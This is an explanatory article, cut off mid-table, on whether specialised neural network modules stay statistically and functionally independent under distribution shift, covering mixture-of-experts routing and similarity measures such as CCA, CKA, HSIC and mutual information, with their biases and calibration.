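# Measuring whether specialised neural network modules stay independent when the data change

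## What it means for neural network modules to be independent

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another, until the outputs fit a set of examples. In some networks, separate modules do this work. A module is a part of the network that researchers treat as a single component with its own activations, the values its neurons take for a given input.

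A network might receive pictures of single objects and have to name each object's shape and colour. One module handles shape, another handles colour, and a final layer joins their outputs into a label such as "red square". The shape module represents each picture as a vector of activations. If the module is fully specialised, this representation changes when a heart replaces a square but stays the same when a blue square replaces a red one. Most real modules are not fully specialised. When colour affects the shape module's activations, the effect is called leakage.

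Researchers want to know whether two specialised modules stay independent when the images differ from those in training. They usually measure how closely the modules' activations are correlated. What a correlation means depends on where the modules came from and which kind of independence they are testing.

### Modules by design and modules found after training

An engineer could fix the boundary between shape and colour before training by giving each module its own neurons and its own training target. Many large language models contain modules whose boundaries are set in advance, in an architecture called a mixture of experts. A layer of such a model has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word).

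*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes how gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 32 experts in each of its 24 layers, selects and combines experts. The router multiplies the token's current representation by a learned matrix and adds a learned bias, which gives one score per expert. It keeps the four highest scores and converts them into positive weights that add up to one. The four chosen experts then process the token, and the layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results. The conversion is usually a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total of the exponentials. For example, if a router kept only two experts, with scores of 2 and 1, their weights would be about 0.73 and 0.27. The remaining experts do not process the token, and in the formal account of *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), neither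 their outputs nor their scores enter the result.

Some models have many more experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 384 routed experts and one shared expert per layer. Six of the routed experts run for each token, and the shared expert runs for every token. In the first three of these layers, a fixed hash function assigns the routed experts based on the token's ID, so the choice is not learned.

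This procedure does not tie an expert to a subject that a person would recognise, and whether experts specialise by subject anyway is still disputed. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied single neurons, rather than whole experts, in six models. They scored each neuron's contribution on text from areas such as mathematics, medicine and code, and kept the top 6.25 per cent. The sets of neurons selected from two samples of the same area overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples from different areas. But the neurons for one area sat in experts that also served others. So these models do contain specialised groups of neurons, but the groups do not match the experts that the engineers defined.

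Researchers can also take a trained network that wasn't designed with separate modules and look for parts that behave as modules. Training can produce such parts, and *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a case in which adding a constraint to training was enough to make the wiring modular. But a module found this way need not be a group of neurons. Suppose one neuron carries shape plus colour and another carries shape minus colour. Neither neuron is specialised, yet their sum depends only on shape and their difference only on colour, so an experimenter can erase the sum and leave the colour information intact.

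Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such combinations, known as subspaces. One of their test cases was a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, trained on 11 cognitive tasks. For two tasks that share no computational requirements, they measured how selectively removing each part harmed its own task. Groups of neurons scored 0.00 on their selectivity index, while subspaces of the same network scored up to 0.47. A study that finds no modules among a network's neurons may therefore have missed modules that exist as subspaces.

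### Three senses of independence

Structural independence is a property of the wiring: few connections run from one module to the other. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained pairs of small modules, each of which received the image of one handwritten digit, and varied the fraction *p* of possible connections between the two. For their network a standard measure of structural modularity comes to

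Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p),

which is 0 when every possible connection exists and 0.5 when none does. Even above Q = 0.4, where by this formula fewer than one in nine of the possible connections remain, the modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum. Sparse wiring is thus poor evidence, at least in this simple setting, that two modules do separate jobs.

Statistical independence is a property of modules' activations over a particular set of inputs, so it makes sense to call two modules statistically independent only if the inputs are named. Two modules are statistically independent when knowing one module's activations gives no information about the other's. Suppose that the pictures show squares, ellipses and hearts in red, yellow and blue, with all nine combinations equally common. A picture's shape then gives no information about its colour, so if each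 module responds only to its own attribute, their activations are statistically independent. If the same two modules are given only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, the colour module's activations can be predicted exactly from the shape module's, although neither module has changed.

Two modules are functionally independent if researchers can change or disable one without affecting what the other does. Béna and Goodman call this property separate modifiability and list it among the marks of a functionally modular system. Disabling a part to see which abilities suffer is called ablation. The clearest result it can give is a double dissociation, in which the network fails at shapes but still names colours without its shape module, and fails at colours but still names shapes without its colour module. The network that sees only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts can pass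 this test perfectly. Its modules are then functionally independent even though, on those pictures, they are as statistically dependent as two modules can be.

Correlation data alone cannot settle the functional question. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates this with invented measurements of two genes. Both genes show the same strong correlation with a trait of an organism, and only an intervention distinguishes them. One gene causes the trait, so knocking it out weakens the trait. The other only shares a common cause with the trait, so knocking it out has no effect on the trait.

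Papers use "functional" modularity in different senses, so readers have to check what each paper measures. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes it from correlations between activations, by analogy with functional connectivity in neuroscience. This is a measure of statistical structure. *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* reserves the term for modules that appear only in the behaviour of some neurons, unlike architectural modules, which follow from explicit connections.

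### Independent mechanisms, dependent variables

The hope that modules will stay independent on new data owes much to research on cause and effect, especially the principle of independent causal mechanisms. In Schölkopf and von Kügelgen's version, the process that generates a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". Each of these modules is a mechanism in the world, the rule by which a variable arises from its causes.

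Their example is a set of weather stations. Altitude and average temperature are strongly correlated because height makes the air colder. Austria and Switzerland have their stations at different heights, so the distribution of altitudes, p(A), differs between the two countries. The physical law that gives the temperature at a certain altitude, p(T | A), should be much the same in both. Someone who learned p(A) and p(T | A) in Austria could therefore keep p(T | A) for Switzerland and replace only p(A). Someone who learned p(T) and p(A | T) instead would have to replace both, because the distribution of temperatures and the likely altitude of a station averaging 5 degrees both depend on how many stations each country has at each height.

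Mechanisms can be independent in influence, meaning that changing one does not change the others, and in information, meaning that knowing one does not help to work out another. Neither condition requires the variables to be uncorrelated. Altitude and temperature, for example, are correlated everywhere because a mechanism links them. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) states that "independent" here does not refer to the statistical independence of random variables. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019), which applied the idea to neural network design, gives the example of two balls whose motions a model can treat as separate mechanisms even though gravity couples both to the Earth and, weakly, to each other.

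In a neural network, the counterpart of a mechanism is the rule by which a module turns inputs into activations. The shape module and the colour module can follow entirely separate rules and still have correlated activations, because the objects in the pictures come in matched shapes and colours. Two modules can also share information without influencing each other. If engineers make both modules by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model, they can later alter either copy without changing the other, but someone who has studied one copy already knows a good deal about the other because the two share a component. Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?*, built a language model whose modules were meant to act as independent mechanisms, but all of those modules began as the same pretrained model.

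### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it receives later. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and those from a different source are called out-of-distribution. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) classifies these shifts using simple coloured shapes, much like those in the pictures above.

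The simplest change in the data is a new value, as when a network trained on red, yellow and blue objects is shown a green one. The colour module has not been trained on green, and we don't know what the shape module will do, because nobody has observed it on green objects. Low-data drift is a milder variant, in which green appeared in training, but rarely.

The correlation between factors can also change even when every individual value appeared in training. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a training set that contains only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, and a test set that contains every combination of colour and shape in equal numbers. A network can classify the training shapes perfectly from colour alone, but it will then fail when colour no longer predicts shape. Real data contain weaker correlations of this kind.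 Béna and Goodman mention that horses tend to appear against green backgrounds and cars against grey ones, and in their experiments strong correlation between the two digits during training prevented the modules from specialising. Factors that were unrelated in training can also become correlated afterwards, and this alone may increase the correlation between the modules' activations.

Lastly, the data may contain new combinations of familiar factors. For example, red objects and hearts may both be common in training, but never a red heart. ACRE, one of the reasoning datasets that Gendron and colleagues used, has a test set with pairings of shape and colour that are absent from the training set. Strictly speaking, this is an extreme change in correlation, in which a pairing's frequency rises from zero. It deserves separate treatment because independent modules ought to help most here, since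 a shape module that ignores colour should process a red heart in the same way as the hearts it was trained on.

### What can change when the weights do not

Engineers normally freeze a network's weights after training, so the shape module applies the same function to a new picture of a green heart as it did to the last training picture. The wiring between modules, and with it their structural independence, also stays the same. Saying that modules "lose" their independence on new data must therefore mean that the same modules behave differently on different inputs.

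Modules can become more correlated on new data for at least three reasons. The inputs themselves may be correlated, as when shapes and colours that were mixed in training are matched in the new data. The new inputs may also expose leakage that the training data did not reveal. Suppose the shape module detects outlines by their contrast with a black background. Red, yellow and blue objects all stand out well enough for its activations to depend on shape alone. A dark brown object produces faint outlines and weak activations, so the module's response now varies with colour. Finally, both modules may rely on the same shared component when an input is unlike the training data. Gendron and colleagues found that their modules were more correlated at test time than in training, but this result alone is compatible with all three explanations.

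Results on functional independence also depend on the inputs used. A connection from the colour module to the shape module may carry nothing useful on familiar pictures, so disabling the colour module does not impair shape naming, but the shape module's output might depend on that connection when the objects are brown.

This matters for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers often describe what a module does, such as "this module detects shape", and check the description against the data they have. Suppose that all the squares in those data are red and nothing else is. A module that responds only to redness will then pass for a detector of squares, because it is active for every square and inactive for everything else, and ablating it destroys the network's ability to name squares. The error becomes apparent when the network is shown a red heart,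 which also activates the module.

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that a statistical model's predictions are accurate only while the experimental conditions stay the same, and that accuracy on a test set is too narrow a standard for a system that people will use under other conditions. The same reasoning applies to descriptions of modules, although the paper does not discuss them, because such a description is a prediction of how the module will respond. Schölkopf and colleagues also expect modules that match real causal mechanisms to behave similarly across many environments, so that a system in new surroundings would have to adapt only a few of them. Checks on familiar data do not show whether the modules of an actual network match such mechanisms.

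## How the similarity of two modules' activations is measured, and how the measures have been tested

To compare the shape module with the colour module, a researcher runs the same n pictures through both and records every neuron's activation. Each module's activations form a matrix with one row per picture and one column per neuron. The shape module's matrix, X, has p₁ columns, and the colour module's matrix, Y, has p₂. Both matrices list the pictures in the same order. For most measures, the researcher also centres both matrices by subtracting each column's mean from every entry in that column, so that a neuron with the same activation for every picture contributes nothing.

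Many measures reduce two such matrices to a single score, and they differ mainly in which changes to a representation affect that score. Renumbering a module's neurons, for example, changes the representation but not the network's output, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) classifies the measures by their invariances, the changes that do not affect a score.

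### Pearson correlation and cosine similarity

Pearson correlation compares one neuron in each module. If x and y are the centred columns of the two neurons, with one entry per picture, then

r = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²).

The correlation r is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Adding a constant to a neuron's activations, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves r unchanged. To compare whole modules, researchers can correlate each neuron in one module with the same-numbered neuron in the other and average the results.

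The average is meaningful only if the paired neurons correspond. They do, at least at first, when engineers fine-tune both modules from copies of one pretrained model, because neuron 1 in both copies began as the same neuron. Neurons in modules trained from separate random starting weights don't correspond in this way, so two such modules could have exactly the same representation, with the neurons in a different order, and still get an average close to zero.

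Cosine similarity compares the two activation vectors, a and b, that the modules produce for a single picture:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Researchers then average the score over the pictures. The two modules must again have the same number of neurons in the same order. The score depends only on the angle between the two vectors, not on their lengths.

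Researchers often compute cosine similarity without centring the activations (subtracting their mean), and a shared mean can then inflate the score. Suppose each module's vector is the sum of a fixed part of length 3 and a part of length 1 that varies with the picture. The fixed part is the same in both modules and for every picture. The two varying parts are unrelated, and they are at right angles to each other and to the fixed part. The cosine is then 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, although one module's response to a picture doesn't help to predict the other's. Subtracting the mean lowers the cosine to 0. Fine-tuned copies of one model are likely to share such a fixed part, so an uncentred cosine doesn't reliably show whether they respond independently.

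### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does not require matching neurons. It searches for the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly with each other. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. The search then continues for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has found as many pairs as the smaller module has neurons. If that number is p₁, a common summary is the average of the squares:

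R² = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … ) / p₁.

This score stays the same after any invertible linear transformation of either module's activations, such as reordering neurons, mixing them or stretching them by any nonzero factor. One argument for such a broad invariance is that the next layer could undo the transformation with its own weights and produce the same output.

But Kornblith and colleagues proved that every measure with this invariance gives the same result once a module has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, whatever the module represents, so the score is useless for wide modules. For example, if the activations of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 pictures are linearly independent, a weighted sum of them can reproduce any list of 1,000 numbers, including any pattern in the other module, so the search always finds perfect correlations.

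Two variants are designed to reduce this problem. Both use principal components, the directions in which a module's activations vary, ranked from largest variance to smallest. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) discards the smallest components before computing correlations. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps them but gives more weight to canonical correlations that account for more of the representation.

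### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts by comparing pictures with one another inside each module. In the shape module, the matrix K = XXᵀ holds the dot product of the activation vectors for every pair of pictures. Its entry for two squares will be large and positive, and its entry for a square and a heart will be lower. The matrix L = YYᵀ does the same for the colour module. Linear CKA measures how well the two matrices agree:

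CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score is 1 if both modules arrange the pictures in the same way, up to overall size. The numerator also equals the sum of the squared dot products between every neuron's column in X and every neuron's column in Y, so CKA is 0 only if no neuron in one module has a linear relation to any neuron in the other. If each module has a single neuron, CKA is r², so a Pearson correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a CKA of 0.25.

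Rotating a representation, or multiplying all of it by one number, does not change CKA. Reordering neurons is a special case of rotation. Replacing one neuron for shape and one for colour with a neuron for shape plus colour and a neuron for shape minus colour is a rotation combined with a rescaling, so it doesn't change CKA either. Stretching some directions more than others does change CKA, and Kornblith and colleagues argue that it should, because directions in which the activations vary a lot are not interchangeable with those in which they vary little. Networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal components, and they learn along the high-variance directions first.

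The effect on the measurement of leakage can be large. Suppose the shape module has one direction for shape, with a variance of 100, and another into which colour leaks, with a variance of 1. The colour module has a single direction for colour, with a variance of 100, and shapes and colours are unrelated in the pictures. CCA gives a canonical correlation of 1, while linear CKA is about 0.01. Both values are correct, because the colour module's activations can be fully recovered from the shape module's, but very little of the shape module's variation has to do with colour.

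The quantity behind CKA is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised to test whether two sets of variables are independent. Its usual estimate is

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

where H = I − 11ᵀ/n is the matrix that does the centring and tr adds up the diagonal. CKA divides HSIC(K, L) by √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)), which removes the dependence on scale. The matrices K and L need not hold dot products. Any valid kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, will do, and a common choice is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two activation vectors.

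The meaning of a zero score depends on the kernel. If neuron A's activation is the square of neuron B's, and B's values are symmetric around zero, the linear score is 0 even though A depends entirely on B. With a universal kernel, such as the exponential one, a true HSIC of zero implies statistical independence. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with linear and exponential kernels in most of their experiments and generally used the linear one, as have many later researchers. A low linear CKA is therefore evidence of low correlation, which is weaker than independence.

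Papers also use the name CKA for several different calculations. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) compares variants that differ in the kernel, the estimator of HSIC and the final conversion to a score, and reports that they give different values on the same synthetic data. One variant takes the arccosine of the score, which turns a similarity of 0.80 into an angular distance of 0.64. CKA values from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same kernel, estimator and conversion.

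### Mutual information

Mutual information measures statistical dependence of any form, linear or not:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values, or becomes an integral if the values are continuous. It is zero only if the two variables are statistically independent, and recoding either variable in any reversible way leaves it unchanged. Imagine that each module has only three possible outputs, one for each shape or colour. If all nine combinations are equally common, the mutual information is 0. If the three shapes are equally common and each has its own colour, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

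Counting works for three outputs but not for thousands of continuous activations. In a module with 4,096 neurons, each picture will probably produce a different vector. In a sample of 1,000 pictures, each vector therefore occurs once, alongside one vector from the other module, and seems to identify it perfectly. The mutual information estimated from these counts is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, whether or not the two modules are related. Recording only whether each neuron is above or below its median doesn't solve the problem, because 20 neurons already give more than a million possible combinations.

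Practical estimators therefore have to make assumptions about how the activations are distributed, which affect their results. For example, if the activations of both modules are jointly Gaussian, the mutual information can be calculated from the canonical correlations as −½ Σ ln(1 − ρᵢ²), but this calculation, like CCA itself, needs far more inputs than neurons. HSIC cannot replace these estimators because, as Kornblith and colleagues point out, it can detect dependence but does not estimate mutual information.

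| Measure | Must neurons match? | Changes that leave the score the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, neuron by neuron | Yes | Shifting a neuron's activations or rescaling them by a positive number | Meaningless if neuron order is arbitrary |
| Cosine similarity | Yes | Changing the length of either vector | A shared mean inflates it |
| CCA | No | Any invertible linear transformation | Uninformative if neurons are as numerous as inputs |
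| Linear CKA | No | Rotation and overall rescaling | Large components dominate; small samples inflate it |
| Mutual information | No | Any reversible recoding of either module | Very hard to estimate for wide modules |

### How a small test set can fake a rise

Suppose two modules have p neurons each, and every activation is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The modules are unrelated, so their similarity should be close to zero.

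The diagonal of K compares each picture with itself. Every diagonal entry is a sum of p squares, so it is large and positive, about p. The other entries are sums of p products with random signs, which average zero. The same holds for L. In the numerator of CKA, the n diagonal entries therefore contribute about p² each, while the rest cancel out on average, giving np². In the denominator the off-diagonal entries are squared and cannot cancel. The expected total is np(n + p + 1). Dividing one by the other gives

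CKA ≈ np² / np(n + p + 1) = p / (n + p + 1).

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation for two modules of different widths, which reduces to the same expression when the widths are equal.

For two unrelated modules with 4,096 neurons each, the expected CKA score is about 0.80 with 1,000 inputs and 0.08 with 50,000. A researcher who measured CKA on 50,000 training images and then on 1,000 new ones would see it rise about tenfold, even though the modules were unrelated on both sets. New data are often scarcer than training data, so this error looks the same as a loss of independence.

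Murphy and colleagues showed the effect by comparing a random matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns to others with between 10 and 250,000 columns. Their approximation gives a CKA of about 0.07 for 10 columns and 0.71 for 250,000. They then compared two image-recognition networks with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same pictures. With magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, ordinary CKA was as high after the researchers shuffled the recordings among the pictures as it was before, so all of the apparent similarity came from the shape of the data.

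Real activations are not spread evenly over all directions, which makes the problem smaller than the Gaussian example suggests but also less predictable. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, state the exact average of ordinary linear CKA over all ways of shuffling one module's inputs:

average CKA = √(PR(X) · PR(Y)) / (n − 1).

PR is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along a module's principal components in the sample. It serves as an effective number of dimensions. If the variance is spread equally over 50 components and the rest have none, PR is 50. Two modules with 4,096 neurons but an effective dimension of 50 have a chance level of about 0.05 with 1,000 inputs. In the Gaussian case, the formula gives 0.80 again.

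Suppose that new pictures produce more varied activity, and the effective dimension of both modules rises from 50 to 200. With the same 1,000 inputs, their chance level rises from 0.05 to 0.20. A researcher who uses ordinary CKA therefore needs to do more than draw equally many inputs from the training data and the new data. That step is necessary, but a distribution shift can change the chance level on its own.

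### Debiased estimates and shuffled pairs

Since the inflation comes from comparing each input with itself, the usual correction removes the diagonals of K and L before doing anything else. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the standard unbiased estimator of HSIC, which has the form

HSIC = [ A + B / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2C / (n − 2) ] / n(n − 3).

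A is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices without their diagonals. B is the total of all entries in one matrix times the total in the other. C multiplies each row's total in one matrix by the same row's total in the other and adds up the products. The terms with B and C do the centring, so here the researcher starts from dot products of uncentred activations.

Putting this estimate into the formula for CKA gives debiased CKA, which can range from −1 to 1. In Murphy and colleagues' experiments, it was about zero for random and shuffled data. It showed a small positive similarity between the image networks and functional magnetic resonance imaging data, and none for the magnetoencephalography data. Shi and colleagues prove that its average over all shuffles is exactly zero and that the average of its square is 2 / (n(n − 3)), where n is the number of inputs. With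 1,000 inputs, chance scores have a typical size of 0.0014, so even a debiased CKA of 0.01 is well above chance, though this doesn't show that such a small similarity matters.

Debiased CKA has a bias of its own if researchers record only some of a module's neurons, perhaps to save memory. Chun and colleagues found that the score is then too low on average. If γ is the effective dimension of each full representation and Q is the number of neurons recorded from each module, the expected score is the true one divided by

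1 + (γ − 1) / Q.

In one synthetic test, two populations with a true CKA of 1 had 300 dimensions. With 200 neurons from each, the formula predicts a score of about 0.40. Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that also corrects for missing neurons. Neuroscientists cannot record every neuron, but researchers who study artificial modules usually can, which avoids the problem. If they record only a sample, a fall in effective dimension on new data will raise the score even though the true similarity has not changed.

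Any measure, including those without a debiased version, can be calibrated by shuffling. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe the procedure. The researcher computes the score s for the correctly paired activations, then shuffles the rows of Y so that each picture's shape activations sit beside another picture's colour activations, and computes it again. After 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, counting the original. The threshold τ is the 191st smallest, which corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The calibrated score is

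(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

If the threshold from shuffled pairs is 0.81, an observed CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.21, and an observed 0.80 becomes 0. The researcher has to repeat the shuffling for the training data and for the new data, because each set has its own threshold.

The guarantee requires inputs that are interchangeable when the modules are unrelated. If the 1,000 pictures were 100 frames from each of ten videos, neighbouring frames would resemble each other, and free shuffling would destroy a pattern that has nothing to do with the relation between the modules. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve such groups. Shuffling also gives a baseline score for unrelated modules, but a score above it may still arise because both modules preserve similarities already present in the pictures. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) devised a separate correction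 for this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*.

Searching for the best match also biases scores upward. Researchers who do not know which layers of two networks correspond often compare every pair and report the highest score. The more pairs they compare, the higher that score will be by chance. Gröger and colleagues showed this with artificial models made of unrelated random layers, where the highest CKA was greater with 128 layers than with two. They correct for it by shuffling the inputs, with the same shuffle for every layer, and finding the maximum again. Repeating this gives a threshold for the maximum rather than for a single comparison.

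Gröger and colleagues used the method to re-examine a claim that networks become more alike as they grow more capable, even if some process images and others text. With 1,024 pairs of images and captions and 204 pairs of models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. The correlation for another measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, stayed near 0.85. This measure takes the k inputs closest to each input in one model, here 10, and counts how many are also among the k closest in the other. Its chance level is k / (n − 1), about 0.01 here, and does not depend on the width of the models. They concluded that networks become more alike in which inputs are neighbours but not in the overall arrangement of inputs.

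Shi and colleagues dispute the second half of that conclusion. The layers with the highest effective dimension tend to set the threshold for the best of many layers, but they may not be the layers that produced the highest observed score. If the chance level of these layers grows faster than the observed score as models get larger, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the language models, the trend in CKA had the same sign before and after calibration. They consider the question of overall convergence open.

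The dispute is about separate networks, but the practical lesson applies to modules too. Anyone testing whether two modules become more correlated on new data should choose the layers before looking at the scores and use the same ones throughout. Neighbour overlap scores also depend on sample size. Shi and colleagues show that with k fixed at 10, a larger set of inputs brings the neighbours closer together and makes the comparison finer, so scores can fall even though the models are the same. Keeping k proportional to the number of inputs largely avoids this.

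### Tests against known differences

A measure can be free of chance similarity and still respond to the wrong differences between networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a good measure should change when a network's abilities change and stay much the same when they do not. They compared CKA, PWCCA and the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the sum of the squared differences left after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible.

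Their first test used BERT, a language model from 2018, in versions that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Such networks behave similarly, so layer 7 of one ought to resemble layer 7 of another. Measured by PWCCA, the two seventh layers were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network, so changing the random numbers affected the measure more than changing the layer did. CKA did better and distinguished the other network's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same network.

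In the second test, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier on what was left to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They also checked whether the reduced representation was further from the original than the representations of two networks with different random starts are from each other.

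| Measure | Components deleted before the distance exceeded that between random starts | Classifier accuracy by then (80% at the outset) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would have achieved 50 per cent, so the representation had lost more than half of its useful information before the difference measured by CKA exceeded that between two random starts. The loss had little effect on CKA because CKA depends almost entirely on the leading principal components. When two representations share their principal components, each component contributes the product of its two variances to the numerator, so a component with ten times the variance in both counts a hundred times as much. A leak from the colour module that accounts for little variance could therefore grow considerably on new data without a visible rise in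 CKA.

Ding and colleagues also used rank correlation to check whether the distances between networks tracked differences in accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means that both put the networks in the same order. For layers at different depths of BERT, all three measures did well, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.91. They did less well at predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data. In one hundred BERT models with different fine-tuning seeds, accuracy on a set of misleading sentence pairs varied from 0 to nearly 60 per cent, and the correlations ranged from 0.46 for CKA to 0.57 for PWCCA. The correlations were between 0.03 and 0.24 on two harder language tests, and about 0.05 for image classifiers on corrupted pictures. All the activations came from familiar data. Used this way, the standard measures in 2021 gave at best a moderate indication of how a network would behave on new data.

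In a much larger comparison, *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs, which are sets of linked items such as papers that cite each other. Two of the six tests checked whether networks with more similar activations also had more similar accuracy or individual predictions. For three others, the researchers trained groups of networks differently and checked whether networks from the same group scored as more similar than networks from different groups. The groups differed in how many training labels were random, how much the researchers altered the training inputs, or how reliably an artificial clue in the input gave away the answer. The sixth test checked whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

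No measure did well everywhere. Ranked over all the tests, CKA came first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity was the best measure for vision, though researchers had seldom used it for this purpose. Like neighbour overlap, it compares sets of nearest neighbours. Preprocessing also mattered: two versions of the Procrustes distance gave quite different results, although they differ only in whether each representation is first scaled to unit size.

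The test with artificial clues is the most relevant to modules, because it checks whether a measure can separate networks that rely on different features, as one classifier might rely on shape and another on colour. Klabunde and colleagues scored this separation, with 1 as a perfect score. CKA scored 1.00 in their vision and graph examples but only 0.38 for BERT on film reviews, where none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64. On this evidence, a high CKA between two modules of a language model gives little reason to conclude that they depend on the same features of the text.

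Both sets of tests compare whole networks or layers that do the same task. Neither includes pairs of modules that ought to be independent, so they don't establish how reliably any measure detects a loss of independence. Researchers also can't assume that a result on one dataset will hold on another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that how well similarities between pairs of models carry over across datasets depends mainly on the models' training objective, and less on their architecture and size.

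### Similar activations and different computations

Suppose the shape module represents the three shapes by three equally spaced points, and the colour module does the same for the three colours. Linear CKA between them is 0 if all nine combinations are equally common, and 1, the highest possible value, if each shape always appears in its own colour. Debiasing and shuffling don't change this, because shape and colour really are correlated in the data. The modules can score 1 even though one still works from outlines and the other from hue, because a similarity score compares the results of two computations on a given set of inputs, and very different computations can have matching results.

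Conversely, two modules can do the same job equally well and still have a lower CKA score than their behaviour would suggest. Shi and colleagues analyse a simple linear network that compresses its input into a representation and then reconstructs the input from it. If training stretches the representation in some directions, the second half of the network can compensate and produce exactly the same output. They prove that, under certain conditions on training, the representations from two runs that find equally good solutions almost never have a CKA of 1, however much data the runs train on.

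The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers altered the representations in several layers of a network until the CKA between them matched values chosen beforehand, while the network's behaviour hardly changed. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that the scores have no intuitive meaning, so it's unclear what a rise from, say, 0.3 to 0.5 would mean in practice.

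Model stitching is a more direct check on whether one representation can replace another. The researcher feeds the activations of one network into the later layers of a second one through a small trained connection, and measures how well the combination performs. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports connections that performed well even though the CKA between the converted activations and the ones they replaced dropped significantly. It also explains that a perfect CKA does not guarantee success, because rotating a layer's activations leaves CKA at 1 but may cause the layers after it, which were trained on the original orientation, to fail. A successful stitch shows that one module's activations contain the information the other network uses, in a form that a simple connection can convert, but it does not show how the module computed them.

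## Mathematical analysis of why correlation between modules can rise on new data

Two modules with frozen weights can become more correlated on new data for different reasons. A model simple enough to solve by hand lets us separate these reasons and work out what to measure to tell which one applies.

### A model of two modules

Suppose two numbers describe each picture: x₁ is how elongated the object is, and x₂ is how red it is. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation across the pictures is r. The shape module, A, outputs x₁. The colour module, B, should output x₂ but also responds to shape:

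A = x₁

B = x₂ + e·x₁

The number e is the leakage. The covariance of the two outputs is r + e. The variance of A is 1 and that of B is 1 + e² + 2re, so the correlation between the modules is

corr(A, B) = (r + e) / √(1 + e² + 2re).

| Leakage e | Input correlation r | Correlation of outputs | Covariance of outputs with x₂ held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
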